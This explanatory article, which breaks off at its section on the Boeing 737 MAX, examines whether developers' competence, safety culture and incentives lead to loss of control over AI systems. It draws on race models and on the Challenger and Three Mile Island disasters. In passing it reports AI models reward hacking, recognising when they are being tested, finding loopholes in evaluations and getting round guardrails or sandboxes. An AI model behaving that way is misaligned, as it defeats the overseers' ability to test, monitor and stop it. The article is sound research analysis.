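# Organisational competence and safety culture as causes of loss of control over AI systems

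## The claim, its terms, and how it could be true or false

In AI safety research, loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably constrain, correct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm. Most research on it examines what AI models can do and what they tend to do. A smaller body of work examines the companies and institutes that build and run the models, and treats an accident as the product of an organisation as much as of a machine. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power have thought this way for decades. Applied to AI, this view suggests the claim that developers who poorly understand the social and ethical consequences of their systems are more likely to build systems they cannot control.

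The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, a developer's poor understanding of what its products do to people causes loss of control, so a developer that improved this understanding, and changed nothing else, would be better able to control its systems. In the weak form, the two merely tend to occur together. A regulator could still treat a bad record on social harm as a warning sign about control, but requiring the developer to hire sociologists might not improve control. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, makes only the weak kind of claim in its own field. It pairs each harm with the main failure recorded in the same incident, and adds that the pairing "asserts documented association, not causal mechanism".

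### Understanding, competence, incentives and culture

Understanding of consequences is how well a developer foresees what its system will do to people and institutions once they use it. A town council that builds a bypass and correctly predicts which shops will lose business has this kind of understanding. Organisational competence is an organisation's ability to do what it intends, which involves testing, monitoring, passing on warnings, making decisions and correcting mistakes. A restaurant that promises nut-free food and keeps nuts out of its kitchen every day is competent in this sense, even if its staff know little about allergies.

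Incentives are the rewards and penalties, such as revenue, rivalry and legal liability, that encourage or discourage caution. For example, a courier paid by the parcel has a reason to speed. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people raise safety concerns, and whether anyone acts on them, when those concerns conflict with other goals. A hospital where a junior nurse can halt an operation over a missing swab has a good safety culture. Where the culture is bad, people often come to accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones didn't lead to disaster, which is called normalisation of deviance. For example, a driver may stop noticing the oil light because the car has kept running.

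Caring about consequences is also different from foreseeing them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health-care model that picked out high-risk patients for extra care, using each patient's past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias but did not see that using past costs would introduce it.

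Safety culture is hard for outsiders to observe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies use a scale from safety engineering, which runs from "pathological" cultures, where people deny problems and blame each other, to "generative" ones, where they look for hidden faults before anything goes wrong. For now, the public has to rely mostly on company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. A score that low could reflect a poor culture or just a lack of detail in the document.

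### How much control has to go before it counts as lost

Researchers disagree about what counts as loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires "no clear path to regaining control". Usage elsewhere is much looser. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails technically counts as loss of control.

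Neither the strictest nor the loosest definition of loss of control is useful for testing the claim. No irreversible catastrophe has happened, so the strict definition leaves no cases to examine, while the loose one applies to every developer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. It distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximal, as in human extinction. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) adds time to the definition. Under its definition, a company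 has lost control of its internal AI systems when its staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt those systems' changes before serious harm follows.

The definition at the start of this page is close to theirs, and a lorry whose brakes have burned out on a long hill meets it. If the lorry then stops in a gravel escape lane, that is a loss-of-control incident, meaning a single escape that later ended. A control failure is a broader and milder category, covering any case in which a system does something its developer did not intend and the developer fails to prevent it or notice it promptly. An example is a garden sprinkler that runs through a week of rain and goes unnoticed until the water bill arrives. Nearly all the documented AI cases are control failures, and a few are loss-of-control incidents. These cases make the claim testable, but what holds for small failures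 may not hold for large ones.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and describes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Control comes in degrees, and any part of the loop can fail. A developer fails at sensing if its staff never read the activity logs, and at deciding if it needs three meetings to approve a shutdown. Control can fail without any component breaking, as in Carlucci and colleagues' example of a safety team that orders an AI system shut down only after the system has done damage, because the alert sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow.

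### Agents, tests and rewards

The recent cases mostly involve AI agents, which are models that take actions over many steps, such as writing and running code, rather than only answering questions. Developers run evaluations to test what a model can do or tends to do, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off to see the model's full ability. Since an agent may try something dangerous during a test, they usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems.

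Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants. A pupil who gets pocket money for high marks may study or may find the answer key, and the marks don't show which. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A model that generally pursues aims or methods its developer did not want is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at finding loopholes in their evaluations and now regularly recognise when they are being tested. A good evaluation result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

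### Two routes by which the claim could be true

One route runs through testing. A developer that misjudges who will use its system, and where, will specify the wrong behaviour, test for the wrong dangers and put its safeguards in the wrong places. The theory comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, people and institutions included. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI the work of one of its pioneers, Nancy Leveson. On Leveson's account a controller, which may be a person or a program, needs four things:

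- a goal that includes the safety limits;
- a means of acting on the process;
- a means of observing its state;
- a model of how the process behaves.

Accidents often occur when the controller's model of the process does not match the real process. The controller then takes an unsafe action, omits a necessary one, acts at the wrong time, or stops an action too soon or too late.

Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Their understanding of the process left out the effects of a false accusation on a household, and many families fell into heavy debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The case is a very strong example of poor understanding but a weak example of lost control, since nothing in Dobbe's account suggests that the government was unable to switch the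 system off.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) comes closer to the claim. This short workshop paper, in circulation since 2020, responds to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a much-cited survey led by Dario Amodei that sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe compared three of the survey's categories with real events.

"Safe exploration" is the problem of a system doing damage while it learns. The paper's two examples are fatal crashes. In one, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and the driver did not override the system, though he could have. US crash investigators named overreliance on the automation among the causes, and found that Tesla's method of checking for hands on the wheel did not keep drivers engaged. The case closely matches the testing route, because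 Tesla's override depended on an alert driver, and earlier research on autopilots had shown that drivers do not stay alert through long stretches of automated driving.

The other crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, does not fit it. Knowing more about pedestrians would not have helped much. Uber's managers could check on their test drivers but rarely did, and the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

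Raji and Dobbe's example of "negative side effects" is Netflix, which exposed private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations and backed down after a lawsuit. They doubt that it would have done so without the unusually strong legal protection that video records have in the United States, which makes this a point about incentives. Their last case, under "scalable oversight" (the problem of checking a system when proper checks are expensive), is IBM's Watson. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a Watson tool that drew on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patient records. No physician trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients. IBM had misjudged the setting, but the hospital never lost control of anything.

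Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. Their cases support this, but only the Tesla crash links a misjudged setting to a serious failure of control. They also chose the cases to illustrate an argument and included no careful developers for comparison. The paper shows that inadequate testing can lead to such a failure, but not how often it does.

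Some evidence suggests that ordinary tests can miss these harms. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

The other route is a common cause. If a company's managers disregard warnings of every kind, its products will hurt people and its systems will slip out of control, but neither problem will have caused the other. Kroll and colleagues list habits that preceded past disasters and that they consider widespread in information technology, including a culture of "no bad news", permanent rush, weak internal controls and short-term financial thinking. Any of these could lead to both harmful products and loss of control. If this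 is the real route, the weak form of the claim is true and the strong form is false, because better understanding would not help a company whose managers ignore what its staff already know.

Carlucci and colleagues show how such habits could weaken control inside an AI company. They modelled a generic developer that uses a coding agent on its own software. Exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of human reviewers stays fixed while the agent's output grows. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all in the same direction, so safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents and have not confirmed that this drift happens anywhere. Their analysis supports a link between competence and control, but not one between control and an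 understanding of social consequences, because no step requires that understanding to be poor.

Most of the writers who supply the theory were not writing about runaway AI. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and want attention on the systems people use today. Extending their argument to loss of control requires separate evidence.

### Three reasons to doubt it

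Social harm and loss of control fall on different people. Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure in which many AI harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake sexual images, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. A runaway agent, by contrast, could harm the developer itself by leaking its secrets or wrecking its code, and Carlucci and colleagues count both among the losses a developer would regard as unacceptable. A perfectly selfish firm might therefore neglect the public but guard its own systems with great care. In that case, its record on social harm would not help predict whether it will lose control of its AI, and could even be misleading.

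This argument is strong for failures that stay inside the company. It weakens as the possible damage grows, because a firm can lose no more than it owns and outsiders bear the rest, as they do with social harm. Competition weakens it further. A firm that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival, so it may knowingly accept a risk to itself.

The two problems also call for different expertise, and a team can be good at one and bad at the other. Predicting how a chatbot will affect a lonely teenager takes psychology and some experience of teenagers, while keeping an agent inside a sandbox takes network security. Dobbe (2025) disputes this division in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, arguing that safety belongs to the whole system of models, operators, users and institutions, and that the dominance of software engineers and computer scientists has narrowed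 the field's idea of it. The argument is persuasive for a benefits agency or a car on a public road. It is less persuasive for an agent under test in a data centre, where the setting is largely a computer network, which software engineers understand. Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "consequences", and whether knowing how people cut corners around a sandbox counts as social understanding or ordinary good management.

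Finally, a developer can borrow its methods of control. It can use a sandbox well without having invented sandboxing or having any deep view of society. Carlucci and colleagues took three hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries and found that two worked on an AI company without modification. The third needed one change, because it assumes that machines behave consistently, and AI agents do not. Public bodies also share tools. But borrowing can make up for a lack of understanding much more easily than for a lack of competence, because somebody still has to operate what the company borrows and keep it matched to each new model.

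Differences between developers could still matter even if all three objections are right. A more radical objection is that any organisation, however good, would fail to solve the technical problem. Another complication is that the least careful developer might determine everyone's level of risk, whatever the others do.

### What would count as evidence

For the testing route, the most useful document is the test plan. The claim gains support if a developer never tested the conditions under which its system failed, and someone who knew the users or the setting would have thought to. The claim is weaker if the developer had tested for exactly that danger, or had described it in writing, and went ahead or failed anyway. Hindsight can distort this judgement, as Dobbe warns in discussing how investigators blame operators. A missing test looks obvious after an accident, so a warning from before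 the event is much stronger evidence than a critique from after it.

The common-cause route requires evidence that the same habit affects both how an organisation treats the public and how it controls its AI systems. For instance, the same managers might have failed to respond to warnings about harm to users and warnings about containment. A company that is careless of the public but keeps tight control of its systems would count against this route, as would a company with an admired ethics programme whose agents escape its control. The objection from self-interest predicts the first kind of company.

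Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more failures than one that does not look. How each developer found out about its incidents, how fast it reacted and what it changed are better grounds for comparison.

The cases deliberately include developers with strong reputations for care, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests other developers' models. They also include developers with weak reputations for care, such as Elon Musk's company xAI. Testing the claim requires both, because a set of only notorious companies could not show whether careful developers fail too. The cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

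## Two models of how the least careful developer can decide the outcome

A developer that understands its systems and runs them competently can still suffer from a disaster another developer causes. Two simple models, both co-authored by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describe how this could happen. In one, every developer means well but some misjudge the danger, while in the other, every developer knows the danger exactly and accepts it to win. The models are useful together because real cases usually mix poor understanding with bad incentives.

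### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several developers could each take a risky step, such as releasing a model with dangerous abilities, and one developer taking it would be enough to expose everybody to the risk. Each cares about the common good and proceeds only if it thinks the step will do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, the developer most likely to take it is the one that most underestimates the harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

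In this model, each developer's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer proceeds if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and has a probability of about 16%. If the errors are independent, all five developers in a group hold back with probability 0.841⁵, or about 42%, so at least one proceeds with probability 58%. With ten developers, that probability is 82%.

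Every developer in this example is equally good at judging danger, and the one that goes ahead just had the worst luck, so a disaster is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it looks. One developer can also achieve only a limited amount by improving. If one of the five became infallible, the chance that somebody proceeds would only fall from 58% to 50%. If one developer's errors became twice as large, the chance would rise to 65%.

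The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because AI developers use similar methods and read the same research. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five takes the harmful step falls to about 41%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single developer. But correlation also makes one of the best remedies less effective. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which would approve the harmful step only about 3% of the time if the five developers' errors were independent, but 16% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

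Similar technology may also encourage haste. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms deciding when to release a product that might be unsafe. A head start is most valuable when the rival's product is also safe, because otherwise the firm has no competitor. Similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together, so greater similarity makes premature release more likely. Under other conditions, the firms release too late because each waits for the other to test the market first.

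Developers also talk to each other, which the basic model leaves out. Talking sometimes works. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its dangers, and a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines. However, people who share all their information can still disagree, and commercial rivals have reasons not to share it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a situation in which a credible warning about a hazard also reveals how far the developer's research has progressed. In this model, the most advanced developers have the most to lose from revealing their progress, so they withhold true warnings more often. It helps to give developers a confidential channel for warnings, with the same reward as for warning publicly.

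A developer can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a higher estimate of the value of going ahead before it proceeds. For one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four developers should proceed only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. When the true value is −1, this cuts the chance that at least one of them proceeds, from 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise treats the curse as a problem mainly for agents who ignore their own fallibility. Understanding one's own judgement, more than understanding society, therefore helps a great deal here, but the calculation requires every developer to have that understanding.

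Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. A chemist too keen on a new drug does little damage, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

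### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops the assumption that everyone means well. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

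A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care which team wins safely, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams then have no reason to differ, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. This is an equilibrium if no team can gain by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

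- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so it gains ε*es*/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters only if it wins, so it loses ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/μ = 1/*n*. Solving for *s*, and remembering that safety can't exceed 1, gives s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)), the same result as in the paper. The chance of disaster is 1 − s*. With μ = 1, it works out as follows:

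| Teams | Enmity | Safety level s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

All of these teams fully understand their situation. Five hostile teams still accept an 80% chance of disaster, because a team that took more care on its own would mostly just let a less careful rival win. If real competition is like this, better understanding would not be enough to prevent a disaster.

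Teams in the model accept these odds even though a disaster is worth 0 to every team, including the winner. The assumption that losing the race is about as bad as a disaster is more doubtful. At *e* = 1 a losing team has nothing left to protect, whereas a real company that comes second may keep its customers and profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn money throughout the race and lose all future profits in a disaster. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and they can restrain themselves without a government. Both firms know the risk in this model, but real firms that underestimated it might race when they should stop. Understanding the risk therefore matters in a way that it doesn't in the 2013 model.

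The race may not have a single winner either. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, and that racing ahead often speeds up rivals because they copy advances so quickly.

### Adding competence

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team gets exactly the safety it chooses. The following extension is illustrative and does not come from their paper. Suppose a safety level of *s* produces a safe AI only with probability *k·s*, where *k* represents competence, lies between 0 and 1, and is the same for every team. A developer with a low *k* may pay for a monitoring team and then lose the team's alerts in a queue.

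A team's own win is now worth *ks* and a rival's win (1 − *e*)*ks*. A team that cuts safety by ε therefore gains ε*kes*/μ and loses ε*k*/*n*. The *k* cancels, so s* is the same as before, and the chance of a safe outcome is k·s*.

The effects of incentives and competence therefore multiply. Two hostile teams with s* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.8 have a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) of a safe outcome. Doubling *k* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of safety by 50 percentage points if the teams take full precautions, but by only 10 points in the five-team race, where s* is 0.2. In this model, differences in competence affect safety, but least when competition is most intense.

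Teams could also differ in competence. If enmity is below 1, a team that knows it is less competent than its rival will take more care, because it would rather the rival win than cause a disaster. A team that wrongly thinks it is as competent as its rival will not take this extra care.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes their race more dangerous. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the chance is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners. If both know everything, it is 42%. (With lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is still the safest.)

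When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up's willingness to cut safety limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would drop its own to just under 0.2 and win, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore cannot set its safety level above 0.3 without risking defeat. In general, this limit is the leader's lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

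This result depends on the highest score winning every time. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only makes winning more likely. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees winning. It is less risky because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm done when rivals discover that they are close.

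What the information is about also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can see whether a rival has stopped. If each sees this immediately, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news is not always better, though, because when the firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

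Falling behind seems especially dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states racing to deploy a risky technology. A lagging state waits if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, but may cut corners if it is very hostile and fairly close to the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. People chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of uncertain length, and falling behind affected their choices more than the level of risk or their own willingness to take risks. Such a game is only weak evidence of how a company's board would behave.

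### When better safety technology leads to more risk

In the competence illustration, a higher *k* always makes the outcome safer because the teams don't change their behaviour in response, but real developers might. If a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at any given level of performance, companies can use it to build more powerful systems at much the same risk as before. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and others in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of such a breakthrough.

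The 2013 race can again illustrate the mechanism. Two hostile teams with μ = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of a safe outcome. Now suppose a new technique prevents one in five of the disasters that would otherwise happen. If the teams changed nothing, the chance of a safe outcome would rise to 60%. But each extra bit of care now prevents fewer disasters, and winning has become more valuable, so both teams cut their safety level to 0.25 and the chance of a safe outcome falls to 40%. A technique would have to prevent more than half of all disasters to improve on the original 50%, and by then the teams would have dropped all their own precautions.

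Modeling Cooperation considers an outright increase in risk very unlikely in practice, because that result depends on restrictive assumptions. A partial loss of the benefit is more plausible. The benefit is most secure when companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they then have little room to take more risk.

### How much one careful developer can change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. With more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or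 not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm can convincingly commit itself to caution, its rivals should slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one lab acting alone. In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Gan fitted the model to the 18 months and the 75%, which come from another group's scenario, so the figures are not forecasts and the comparison between policies is more informative. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

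Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Audits could lower the risk, but each lab would still gain as much from going faster. In the earlier illustration, good audits might raise *k* without changing s*.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

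## Spacecraft, reactors and airliners: what earlier disasters and accident statistics show

Real organisations often get less safety than they choose and don't notice, whereas in the simplest race model each developer gets exactly the amount it chooses. The best records of how this happens come from older industries, where investigators could read internal memos and question the people who wrote them. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are among the most thoroughly documented cases, and in each of them somebody had described the danger before the accident.

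### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected the gas to touch the O-rings.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the warnings back to 1977, when the rocket motor joint opened slightly in a pressure test instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed and sent to the chief engineer for the rocket motor. The first warned of "catastrophic failure", but the commission found no reply to either memo.

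Flights then began to confirm the worry. After the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches. NASA kept flying the shuttle with the same joint design while its engineers and Thiokol's worked out how much damage a ring could take. By March 1984 they put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a joint still sealed with 0.095 inches of the ring missing, so Marshall declared the problem acceptable on a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the latest prediction. Marshall formally restricted further launches, but its booster manager then waived the restriction six times in a row.

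The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process. *System Effects* explains how each step could seem sensible to the people taking it. Some signals were mixed, because flights with damage were often followed by flights without it, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Other signals were weak, because they came from freak conditions that nobody expected to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that it seemed to show the machine was working as predicted. Each decision also went through a formal review, so people who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible for safety.

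Safe returns reinforced this belief far more than they should have. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but that record couldn't rule out a 12% risk of disaster on every flight. Even at that risk, there would have been about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for 26°F (−3°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the O-rings. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, because cold rubber is stiff and might seal too slowly. Their evidence looked weak, since a launch at 75°F had also produced a leak, and NASA's managers challenged them to prove the connection. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, one Marshall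 official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. A senior Thiokol manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its advice.

Most of the evidence linking cold to O-ring damage was available before Challenger's last launch. The managers had compared the temperatures of the damaged flights and found no pattern, but they had left out the undamaged flights. A graph of all the flights would have shown damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

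The senior managers who approved the launch never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that the managers would have gone ahead if they had known. It also found that nobody had invited a safety specialist to the evening's conference call.

Accounts still differ on whether NASA gambled or sincerely misjudged the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan, who rejects the comparison and argues that engineering analysis had convinced people it was safe to fly. Vaughan's account better explains the years before the accident, because NASA did stop flights to fix other faults that it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. It is less convincing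 for the evening before the launch, when the people who knew the joint best opposed flying.

After the Challenger accident, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible and tightened its procedures, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts. This suggests that the managers had not simply gambled. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for years, and NASA had come to accept that too. Vaughan points out that the new safety office never received the direct authority the commission had recommended, and that the programmes being checked still funded the safety offices at NASA's centres.

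Everyone at NASA knew what a failed seal would do to the crew, so none of this involved a poor understanding of social consequences. The case shows that weak competence and culture can lead to a loss of control even in an organisation that fully understands what is at stake.

### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room went out, which suggested that the valve had closed, but the light only showed whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do. More than half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

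In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow sets out the theory that this accident inspired, which is that two properties make some systems prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, which means small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means trouble spreads before anyone can step in, because the process allows no delay and few substitutes. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find another lecturer when one falls ill. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that such systems will eventually have a serious accident however good their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

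Perrow counted four failures that combined at Three Mile Island, any of which the operators could easily have handled alone. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. Even good managers face a dilemma when a plant is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control, because someone with a view of the whole plant has to respond at once, but complexity requires local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can work out what is happening. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without an expensive redesign, and thought that society should abandon some technologies or sharply scale them back.

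*The Need for Change*, the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, described a much less mysterious accident. It called the operators' training "greatly deficient". More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The type of valve that stuck open had already done so nine times at plants from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. In 1977, operators at one of those plants had made the same mistake with the emergency cooling, but in luckier circumstances. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the supplier wrote a memo urging the company to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

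The supplier knew, and some staff at the regulator had similar worries, but the operators did not know. The organisations studied safety questions without reaching decisions, and nobody with power over the instructions had rejected the warning on its merits. They had also concentrated on dramatic accidents, such as a huge pipe breaking, and assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive anything smaller. Safety regulations made this worse, because companies put so much effort into complying that they came to equate compliance with safety.

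The commission also concluded that an accident like this was "eventually inevitable" in an industry with poor training and unread warnings, problems that people could fix. Perrow thought an accident would have come even without those problems. Three of the four failures had happened before, so Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for his theory than its fame suggests. Perrow himself admits that people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

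Perrow also applies the theory more narrowly than many of his readers do. He classes Challenger, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the deadly gas leak at Bhopal as avoidable accidents, caused by large mistakes rather than unforeseeable interactions. On his account, better organisations could have prevented most of the famous disasters of the 1980s.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control.

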